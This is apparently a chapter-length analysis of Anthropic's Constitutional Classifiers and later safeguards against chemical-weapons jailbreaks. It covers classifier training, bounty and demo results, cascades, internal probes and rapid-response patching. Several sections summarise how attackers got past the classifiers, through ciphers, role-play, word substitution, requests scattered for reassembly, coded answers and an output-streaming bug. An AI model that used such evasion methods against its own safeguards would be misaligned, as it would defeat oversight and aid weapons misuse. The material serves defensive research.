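A constitution for these classifiers consists of two lists, one of forbidden content and one of allowed content. The forbidden list that Sharma and colleagues published covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most dangerous chemicals controlled by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and getting around the controls on buying them. A conversation about any one of these stages is forbidden, even if it would leave a weapon-maker far from success. This rule is much like Wang and colleagues' factor of safety. The two papers share authors, which makes a connection plausible but doesn't prove it.

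The permitted list is longer. It includes harmless chemistry such as soap and batteries, harmless subjects outside chemistry such as making a sandwich, and crimes unrelated to chemistry such as planning a bank robbery. Those crimes are on the list because these classifiers were built for a single purpose, and other safeguards have to deal with other crimes. Some entries repeat the language of the forbidden list in a harmless context, such as "purification of natural gas" and developing "release systems" for a computer program. These entries presumably teach a classifier to respond to the subject and not just to alarming words.

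Adding training data from the permitted list improved the detection of harmful material by more than 40% at a fixed rate of false alarms. A classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry raises fewer false alarms, so its developers can set a stricter threshold. In preliminary work, the team found that it could identify harmless subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, add them to the permitted list, and retrain. This is also a cycle of failure and repair, but the failures come from honest users' requests rather than attacks.

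Next, a version of Claude with no training to refuse turns the lists into examples by writing requests that cover every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. No human has to collect dangerous conversations, and changing the constitution produces a new dataset. Sharma and colleagues say this let them adapt the classifiers quickly when they noticed vulnerabilities during development. They do not list those vulnerabilities or say how many rounds of repair there were, which leaves a serious gap in the history.

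The team then creates more examples by changing the form of existing ones while keeping their meaning. Some changes are ordinary, such as translation and paraphrase. Others are known jailbreak techniques, and the program can apply several to the same example. Knowledge of past attacks enters the training data mainly at this step.

Automated red teaming adds another kind of attack. A language model uses descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to outline a long conversation, then fills in each stage. Other models check whether the attack obtains a harmful answer, and successful attacks become examples for the next attempts.

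The team had to repair this procedure too, because training on every attack that counted as successful made the classifiers block too many harmless requests. Many of the attacks had also drifted from the original question, and training on those made the classifiers worse. The team kept only attacks whose answers substantially matched what an unrestricted model would say, and balanced them with harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves against chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report that the attacks and balancing questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

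The first prototype, which outsiders attacked in the bounty program, was trained partly on automated red teaming data, and the team found that this helped. The improved classifiers for chemical weapons, which had the best published results, left this data out because in preliminary experiments the balancing questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they interfered with training. These classifiers still learned from jailbreak techniques through the transformations.

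### The input classifier

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to complete a sentence stating whether a dialogue is harmful. Sharma and colleagues also tried adding a small new component that outputs a score directly, but completing the sentence worked better, probably because it is closer to the model's original training task.

The sentence comes at the end of a page of instructions that also draw on knowledge of attacks. They warn that users may hide a request in innocent text, disguise it as fiction or replace dangerous words with harmless ones. They also tell the classifier to flag anything it cannot understand and any attempt to teach Claude a cipher, whatever the hidden message is.

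Sharma and colleagues compared three starting points for training the classifiers and found that, for both, a model with no safety training worked best. Few people would have guessed this. A model already trained to be harmless treats a broad range of content as harmful, which may include all talk of explosives, and this makes it harder to teach the model a narrow definition.

### Judging an answer before it is finished

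The output classifier gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far the probability that Claude's complete answer will be harmful. If a score passes the threshold, the answer stops. Chatbot users see an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waited for the end would either delay every answer or act too late.

Let pₖ be the estimate after k tokens of an answer that is T tokens long, and let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimizes

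L = λN + Σ B(y, pₖ), summed from k = 1 to T

B is the penalty for a wrong estimate. It equals −ln pₖ for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. N measures how badly the model predicts the next token of the text. Including N, with a weight λ, helps the model keep its general language ability while it learns to classify.

Sharma and colleagues give an example in which the system scores an answer word by word, and four successive scores are 0.02, 0.08, 0.69 and 0.24. If the threshold is 0.6, the system stops the answer at the third word. The drop to 0.24 doesn't matter because the user never sees the fourth word. The system therefore effectively acts on the highest score so far, which runs 0.02, 0.08, 0.69, 0.69.

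Training on the separate scores would ignore this. If the answer is harmless, the four penalties are 0.02, 0.08, 1.17 and 0.27, for a total of 1.55. With the running maximum, the last penalty rises to 1.17 and the total to 2.45. If the harmless answer went on for another hundred words with low scores, the single spike would add 1.17 for each of them, or 117 in total. This large penalty is reasonable because the spike would have kept the user from getting the rest of the answer. If the answer is harmful, the running maximum lowers the total from 8.24 to 7.18, since a low score doesn't matter after the classifier has stopped the answer.

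The running maximum has a drawback. Only the highest-scoring token affects it, so the training program gets little information from the others and can become unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore began with the separate scores and shifted gradually. With sₖ as the score at token k and mₖ as the highest score so far, they used

pₖ = (1 − ω)sₖ + ωmₖ

ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At ω = 0.5, the fourth estimate in the example is 0.465, halfway between 0.24 and 0.69.

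The mathematics here serves product design by making training match the way the system cuts off an answer. It does not specify which attacks the classifier will withstand. The choice to produce a score also served product design. Completing a sentence was more accurate for the output classifier too, but the team accepted lower accuracy because scores made it simpler to check an answer as it appeared.

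A filter that stops an answer partway may already have let through the dangerous part. To check this, the team took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. When the output classifier had flagged an answer, they kept only the text that would have appeared before the system stopped it. In 117 cases, or about 1.2% of the attempts, the user would still have received something harmful.

### What each part stopped

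In the first of two main tests, Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts people had written to attack the prototype and ran them on systems with different safeguards. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unrestricted model would give when asked the question directly.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
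| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

A model with no safety training should answer nearly anything, so it is surprising that these prompts got a useful answer from it only about one time in six. Sharma and colleagues think that the attackers, in trying to get past the classifiers, had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even a model that wouldn't refuse no longer gave the forbidden information. The low final figure is therefore mostly due to the disguises that the classifiers forced attackers to use. Refusal training prevented only about an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the input classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the rest.

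The rates are per prompt and include failed experiments, so they don't measure the chance that a determined person eventually succeeds. The prototype was also far too strict to sell, because it would have blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. The team trained an improved version for the same subject, which had a false-positive rate of about 1.7% and let even fewer of the sampled attacks succeed. That comparison slightly favors the improved version, because nobody had written those attacks to beat it.

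The other test used the improved classifiers for chemical weapons. These were based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team built attacks on ten questions by combining techniques from published research, its own red-teaming of prototypes, and transformations such as ciphers and translation. It kept only prompts that got harmful answers from an unrestricted model, which removed the problem with the first test. According to Anthropic's announcement, 86% of 10,000 prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. No single transformation worked on all ten questions.

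The small fine-tuned classifiers also blocked more attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as a prompted classifier, while refusing fewer ordinary requests and needing less computation. This was true whether Sonnet had only instructions, reasoned step by step, or saw 32 worked examples. The results support the team's decision to move from prompted classifiers to fine-tuned ones.

### What the classifiers cost

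The improved classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which could be chance. They also required an estimated 23.7% more computation. In the team's sample, requests averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. That may explain why a later version of the system focused on screening traffic with less computation.

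The average increase in refusals understates the effect on people who ask about chemistry. On 1,000 real chemistry questions, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the school- and college-level chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the problem to the small model's limited knowledge of chemistry and expect such mistakes to become less common.

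### How much the classifiers owed to known attacks

The scaling tests give some evidence about where the robustness came from. Sharma and colleagues varied one factor at a time and measured how many attacks a classifier caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger models caught more, and this improvement didn't come from extra knowledge of attacks, because the training data stayed the same. Classifiers also improved as the team increased the training data from one sixty-fourth of the full amount to all of it. The additional examples covered more cases within the same constitution and set of techniques.

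The test on transformations is the most direct evidence on the role of past attacks. The graphs in Sharma and colleagues' paper show that the team trained input classifiers with 1, 4, 12, 30 and 66 transformations and output classifiers with 0, 1, 3 and 11. Each classifier used a quarter of the usual amount of data. More transformations generally improved detection, so variety helped even without more data, as it had in CHASE. A developer who knew nothing about jailbreaks would have built a weaker classifier than Anthropic did.

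The transformations applied to the training data mix jailbreak techniques with plain translation and paraphrase. Someone who had never heard of a jailbreak might still think of translating the data. Sharma and colleagues do not report an experiment that removed only the jailbreak techniques, so it is impossible to say how much weaker the classifiers would have been without them.

A request can be disguised in many more ways than an answer, which has to remain useful to the person who asked for it. This may be why there were 66 transformations for inputs and only 11 for outputs. Kim and colleagues had made a similar case for filtering outputs, using the word "purple" as their example, and Zou and colleagues for acting on representations. If they are right, an output classifier should depend less on a catalog of past attacks than an input classifier does.

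The 5,681 held-out attacks offer a partial test of this. They used techniques and transformations absent from the training data, and included new jailbreaks and attacks designed specifically to get past classifiers. Input classifiers did worse on these than on the full set of attacks, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. Training on a technique therefore did help input classifiers, and a larger model could partly make up for the lack of that training.

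Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the full set. This is weaker evidence than it appears that they can work without training on the specific attack, because Sharma and colleagues give two other explanations. The held-out transformations were new to the input classifier, but the answers they produced may have resembled ones the output classifier had been trained on. The new jailbreaks also tended to make Claude write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. An attack that didn't reduce the quality of the answer might have been harder to catch.

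Some of the attacks behind the headline result may have used transformations that also appeared in training. The paper describes the attempts in its comparison as held out, but the announcement gives the figures for 10,000 prompts, nearly twice the number in the held-out set. The team also chose the two classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. With only two thresholds to adjust, it could do little to fit the details of thousands of attacks, so this probably inflated the result only slightly.

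A more serious limit is that the same team wrote the training transformations and collected the held-out attacks, drawing on the same published research and experience with prototypes. The held-out result is still good evidence that the classifiers had learned more than the specific transformations used in training. But the 5,681 attempts were a fixed collection, so they didn't test the classifiers against attackers who change their approach after being blocked. Gemini 2.5 had also looked much safer against stored attacks than against attackers who adapted to it.

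## What paid attackers found and how the classifiers were rebuilt

Anthropic had already tested its prototype against people who could adapt their attacks, in a bounty program it announced in August 2024. HackerOne, which organizes payments to outsiders for finding security flaws, ran the program. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, nearly all from a pool of 800 applicants, and told them how the system worked. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

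Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. None of them found a universal jailbreak in two months.

The often-quoted figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The team divided the program into short blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person sent a query, and chose the block length that best matched the hours reported by 69 participants. This gave 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants may have overstated their hours, which would make all these figures too high.

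A bigger problem with the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that blocked everything would have stopped every attack in the bounty. The trial therefore showed that a strict enough pair of classifiers could hold off skilled attackers for two months, but not whether a pair that customers would tolerate could do the same.

### Grading the answers

Paying attackers requires a rule for what counts as success. Sharma and colleagues had a version of Claude without safety training answer each question, then had a language model compile a rubric of the key points that commonly appeared in those answers. An answer obtained by an attacker earned a point for each rubric item it included, and passed if it scored at least half the average of the unrestricted answers. If those averaged 10 points out of 12, an attacker needed 5.

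The participants submitted 113 reports, of which 85 were valid. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the halfway mark, and none answered all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

The rubric was easier to beat than the classifiers. Many of the best-scoring reports had replaced the forbidden question with a vague, harmless one whose answer included the right technical terms. One submission scored 8 out of 12 on a question about a toxin without mentioning the toxin or the plant it comes from, while an unrestricted model's answer scored 10. Other participants gained points by getting Claude to write very long answers. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the high-scoring answers and judged many of them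 much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores implied.

That is a developer's reading of its own test, but the published examples support it. The same flaw also weakens the test's favorable results, since participants who could get paid by satisfying the rubric had less reason to look for a real break. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants needed only half the full detail to be paid and might have found stronger attacks with better incentives. But participants also learned which of their answers had passed and usually got a second try, help that a novice trying to build a real weapon would not have.

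One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. No theory of robustness would have predicted this error, because the classifier had worked correctly. Cunningham and colleagues later had similar problems while developing the next system and concluded that bugs in the surrounding software can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak.

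### The public demo

Anthropic opened a second trial to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025. It had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons, and Claude graded the answers. According to Anthropic's announcement, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. The announcement's chart shows 339 users passing the first question, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who didn't pass it.

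Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one to have a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

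The automatic grader made mistakes here too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because it was a model trained to avoid such material. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of gradings would have changed on a second run. Most users tried again, and Anthropic regraded the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, so these errors probably didn't change the result.

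Attackers broke the demo's system after about as much work as had gone into attacking the prototype without success. Anthropic had made the classifiers less strict since the prototype, which may be why, but the two trials also differed in several other ways. The demo had fewer questions, its grader gave immediate feedback, and Anthropic announced a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak on the third day. With only one success in the demo and none in the prototype trial, it isn't possible to tell how much each difference mattered.

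Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week-long demo. In a deployed system, it could have watched for users who repeatedly triggered them and repaired weaknesses as they were found. The demo therefore measured how long a fixed defense lasts under attack, but did not test patching.

The winning participants used familiar methods: ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection. The input classifier's instructions had already covered the first three. Training against these attacks had made them harder to use but had not stopped them. Anthropic said it would use the results in future versions.

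### Judging question and answer together

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) records that in May 2025 one invitation-only bounty ended and another began, this time on the classifiers protecting the new Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues published the redesigned system in January 2026, and their paper shows how attacks led to the redesign.

The first system had one classifier that read only the user's prompt and another that read only Claude's answer. Attackers exploited this separation in two ways. They scattered a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and had Claude reassemble it, so the input classifier did not detect the request. They also had Claude disguise its answer, sometimes so thoroughly that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier did not read.

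The designers had foreseen part of this problem and relied on the input classifier to catch any attempt to set up a coded answer. The attackers got around the classifier by hiding the setup too.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the weakness as a finding from their testing and do not cite Glukhov and colleagues' 2023 argument about coded answers. A reader of that argument could have predicted that an output classifier would fail this way, but not that the input classifier would protect too little in practice.

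These disguises made Claude less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Either drop would seriously hamper an attacker who needs reliable chemistry. But the difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

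The remedy was an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, as before, then scores the conversation repeatedly as Claude writes, using both the prompt and the answer so far. A strange reference in the answer is much easier to interpret alongside the text that explains it. Requests split into scattered pieces are also easier to catch, because Claude often reassembles the pieces in its answer in a way that looks like a cipher, and the classifier has already learned to block ciphers.

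The team let its ordinary input classifier read the answer too, without needing to train anything new. Attacks clearly prompted the repair, but the repair removed the separation between input and answer that had made those attacks possible, and added no examples of them to the training data. That gives some reason to expect it to work against disguises nobody has tried yet.

It also raised the total cost of the safeguard by 50%, because a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now had to read the answers, a job that a smaller model had done before.

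### Thirteen breaks against two

To test whether the exchange classifier was more secure, Cunningham and colleagues compared how often paid attackers broke each system. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. The table also includes the two later systems, and it gives each system's compute relative to the separate classifiers, which are set at 100.

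| System | Model protected | High-risk breaks | Attack queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

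Attackers found 0.0187 breaks per thousand queries in the separate classifiers and 0.0088 in the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the change cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half.

The counts are too small to establish this. Suppose the two systems were equally strong and each break was independent of the others. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so each of the 15 breaks would have had a 24.5% chance of falling on it. The chance that two or fewer would do so is

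0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

Two equally good systems would produce a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because breaks are not independent. Someone who finds a weakness is likely to find another attack that exploits it.

The improvement looks even smaller when only universal jailbreaks, those that got answers to all eight questions, are counted. Four of the old system's 13 breaks were universal, compared with one of the exchange classifier's two. Per query, the old system's rate of universal jailbreaks was only about 30% higher. The exchange classifier's universal jailbreak took longer to find, at 100 hours compared with an average of 27 for the old system's four, but these times are self-reported and the 100 hours is a single case.

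The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But Opus 4 might refuse more attacks by itself, which would make its classifier look better than it was. It might also be better at giving useful answers through a disguise, which would make the classifier's job harder.

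The exchange classifier should be more secure because it processes everything the old pair did and can also detect how the two halves of an exchange fit together. That argument is stronger evidence than the figures of 13 and 2.

### A cheaper first look

The next change was made to save money. In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger one. The arithmetic appears in an earlier study by several of the same researchers, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, published in 2025. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share f of traffic goes on to the second, then the average cost is

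c₁ + f·c₂

In the 2026 system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second stage on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, or 43% as much. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total, so it was the obvious place to look for further savings. Together, the cascade, newer models and more efficient software reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier.

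A false alarm in the first stage only leads to a second check, so the team could set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already warned that attackers might exploit the weaker first stage. On their fixed test data, however, a cascade sometimes did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. They think the weak model cleared harmless prompts that the strong one would have flagged by mistake. They cautioned that this benefit might disappear against someone looking for prompts that get past the first stage.

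Paid attackers found five high-risk breaks in 569,000 queries, a rate of 0.0088 per thousand, almost the same as for the exchange classifier. The saving apparently came with little or no loss of security. By then, however, the team had raised the bounty's top payment to $35,000 and paid relatively more for universal attacks. It had also replaced four of the eight questions and given participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice. Most of these changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the cascade's result a little more impressive, though the new questions may have been harder.

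No attack in the bounty got the cascade to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks in this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Since the bounty participants missed jailbreaks that existed, a similar result for any other version is weak evidence that none exist, and mainly shows what these participants could find for this much money.

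### Probes inside Claude

The team replaced the first stage with a probe, which needs even less computation because it uses representations that Claude already computes. Zou and colleagues had tested such probes in 2024. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

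Cunningham, Peng and colleagues originally wanted an alternative to a separate classifier that would use less computation, so they looked for computations they could reuse. They considered building the protection into Claude, for example with circuit breakers. They decided against this because it could have side effects on the model, would complicate training, and would make patching less flexible. The last reason supports the view that developers have avoided rerouting because they want safeguards that are easy to repair.

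The probe gives each token t a score

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of Claude's representations at that token from all layers joined together, and the weights W and the constant b are learned in training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a score into a probability.

One misleading token could stop a harmless answer, so the team averages the scores over the latest M tokens during training:

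z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

where the small m in the last subscript also stands for M. They used M = 16. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8. That one token by itself would give a probability of harm of more than 99.9%, but the average score is −3.25, which gives about 4%. If all 16 tokens score 2, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Sustained evidence therefore counts for more than one spike. In service, the program uses a moving average that gives older tokens steadily less weight,

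new average = a × latest score + (1 − a) × old average

because this requires storing only one number. Here a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

The probe also has to cope with answers that start harmlessly and become harmful later. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would penalize the probe for correctly giving the opening a low score. The first output classifier had the same difficulty, and Sharma and colleagues had dealt with it by using the highest score so far. For the probe, the team weighted the penalties instead:

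L = Σ wₜ B(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

As before, B is the penalty for a wrong estimate. The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores, and the team set it to 1.

If three positions have average scores of −3, −3 and 2, the last gets 98.7% of the weight. When the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 if all three positions counted equally, so the probe is penalized very little for scoring the opening as harmless. When the exchange is harmless, the loss is about 2.10, nearly all of it from the false alarm at the last position.

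Smoothing and weighting each lowered the attack success rate on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, and using both worked best. The weighted loss did better than the running maximum from the first generation. With all layers included, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

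Cunningham and colleagues tested only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train the classifiers. This makes the test fairer, but it also implies that other red-teamers' exchanges had been used in training. The paper doesn't report how many of those exchanges there were or how much they contributed.

### When the saving also improved security

The team then found that the probe and the separate classifier worked better together than either did alone. It averages their scores in the final system:

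z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so a high probe score can outweigh a low classifier score.

To see why the combination helps, Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation between the scores that different classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between two separate classifiers of different sizes, although all of them had learned from much the same data. This measurement supports the swiss-cheese argument for layers. When comparing combinations, the team chose the weights using the test data, which makes the result look better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

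Anthropic also argues for probes on the grounds that an attacker can trick Claude's output far more easily than its internal representations, but this argument has less support. Adaptive attacks beat circuit breakers, which also rely on representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, because probes are part of the model being attacked. Their own attack data came from people who had been trying to beat other safeguards. The trial of the final system is better evidence because its participants were attacking the probe and the classifier together.

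Anthropic has continued to reuse Claude's own computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a later layer in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding, and reports that the layer has helped improve the other classifiers.

### The system that went into production

In the finished design, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then averages the two scores. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier. Because the probe uses almost no computation, the whole system needs about 0.055 times as much as running the classifier on all traffic, one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. It uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the original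 exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that protecting Claude Opus 4 with this system would add roughly 1% to the model's computation.

The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but that 0.38% could have been due to chance. In the team's comparison on production traffic, the separate classifiers refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less than the final system.

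Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk break, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. That is the lowest break rate of the four systems, but if the final system and the separate classifiers were equally strong, the same comparison as before gives about a 15% chance of a result this favorable. The trial also involved less than half as many hours as the public demo. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government institutes and FAR.AI for testing various versions but don't report what those testers found on this one.

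The three later systems all judge answers in the context of their prompts, and pooling their results makes the case for the redesign stronger. Attackers found eight high-risk breaks in 993,000 queries against these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. If the designs were equally strong and the breaks independent, a difference this large in favor of the new systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. The protected models, questions and payments also changed, so this figure is only a rough guide.

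Attacks continued to prompt changes after this system was introduced. In July 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic had added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 in response to a particular jailbreak, and that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

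## How developers maintain safeguards in service

The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 was a repair to a system already in use, and the company's researchers had been studying how to make such repairs quickly since at least 2024. In November of that year, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers stop looking for a defense that resists every jailbreak and instead learn to notice new jailbreaks and quickly block similar ones. It cited the poor record of fixed defenses in image recognition, and said that attackers had broken representation rerouting within hours of its release. Sharma and Perez, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the first Constitutional Classifiers.

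### Learning from a single example

Rapid response begins when a developer notices a successful jailbreak. A language model summarizes the trick and writes new attacks that apply it to other harmful requests, a step Peng and colleagues call proliferation. They had the model make 1,000 attempts for each strategy. The developer then trains an input filter on the new attacks, mixed with ordinary requests, so that it learns to recognize the trick and not just the original prompt.

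Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using examples of an attack to block similar ones. They tested these methods on six attack strategies, including ciphers, prompts packed with examples of a model complying, and conversations that drift slowly toward a forbidden subject. Each strategy also had a variant that the defender never saw, such as a different cipher. The same input filter, Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn.

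| Method | What the developer does after seeing an attack |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the filter | Trains the filter on the attack and its copies |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write search patterns that match the attacks |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a small classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts |
| Examples for the filter | Shows the filter the five most similar known attacks before it decides |
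| Defensive text | Adds wording to the user's prompt that neutralizes the attack |

Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut successful attacks by 99.6% on the original strategies and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Text patterns also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the variants, presumably because a pattern matches particular wording.

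Proliferation accounts for much of this. When the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, 12% of all attacks succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated examples. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test may slightly understate that increase, because fine-tuning also taught the filter what ordinary requests in this test collection look like.

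Rapid response relies on a modest prediction instead of a theory of robustness, namely that attacks come in families and that seeing one member is enough to anticipate most of the others. The results support this for six families, but Peng and colleagues wrote the variants in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained filter. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how rapid response worked might design attacks to exploit it.

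The method also depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognize a jailbroken answer, but only after the user has received it. In their test, an automatic judge checked whether each attack had worked. In service, an attacker with an effective jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. The paper suggests bounties and monitoring, and points out that these work best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. Even then, a repair comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

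### A commitment that came before the method

Anthropic had by then committed to stronger safeguards for more capable models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* dates the first version of the policy to September 2023. The policy's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies when the company cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the safeguards it planned for that level.

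Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) explains how the company understood its obligation under its own policy. The policy requires safeguards to make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and it lists seven criteria. One of them makes repair part of the standard by requiring the company to show that it will find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough to keep the system from adding much to an attacker's power.

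When Anthropic made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company promised to change that before it knew how. It based the goal on a judgment about which route to catastrophe was most likely, rather than on a theorem or a single attack.

The policy's wording was open to interpretation. Anthropic read it as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected any reading that would require safeguards to be 100% effective. This reading is sensible because the policy provides for quick repairs, which are needed only if some attacks succeed. However, Anthropic itself wrote the policy, interpreted it and decided that it had complied.

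### The May 2025 plan

Anthropic's ASL-3 plan centers on Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations as they happen. Slower, more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterward. A bounty program pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login credentials. Some customers with a legitimate need can use models without the classifiers blocking their answers, after Anthropic vets them by hand.

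Once Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a basic weakness may require a new design, which takes weeks or months. The plan's possible later measures include classifiers that run on a model's internals, like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system.

Anthropic tested the quick kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts that people had written to attack its first prototype. It split them by date, generated variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, though putting it into service could take days.

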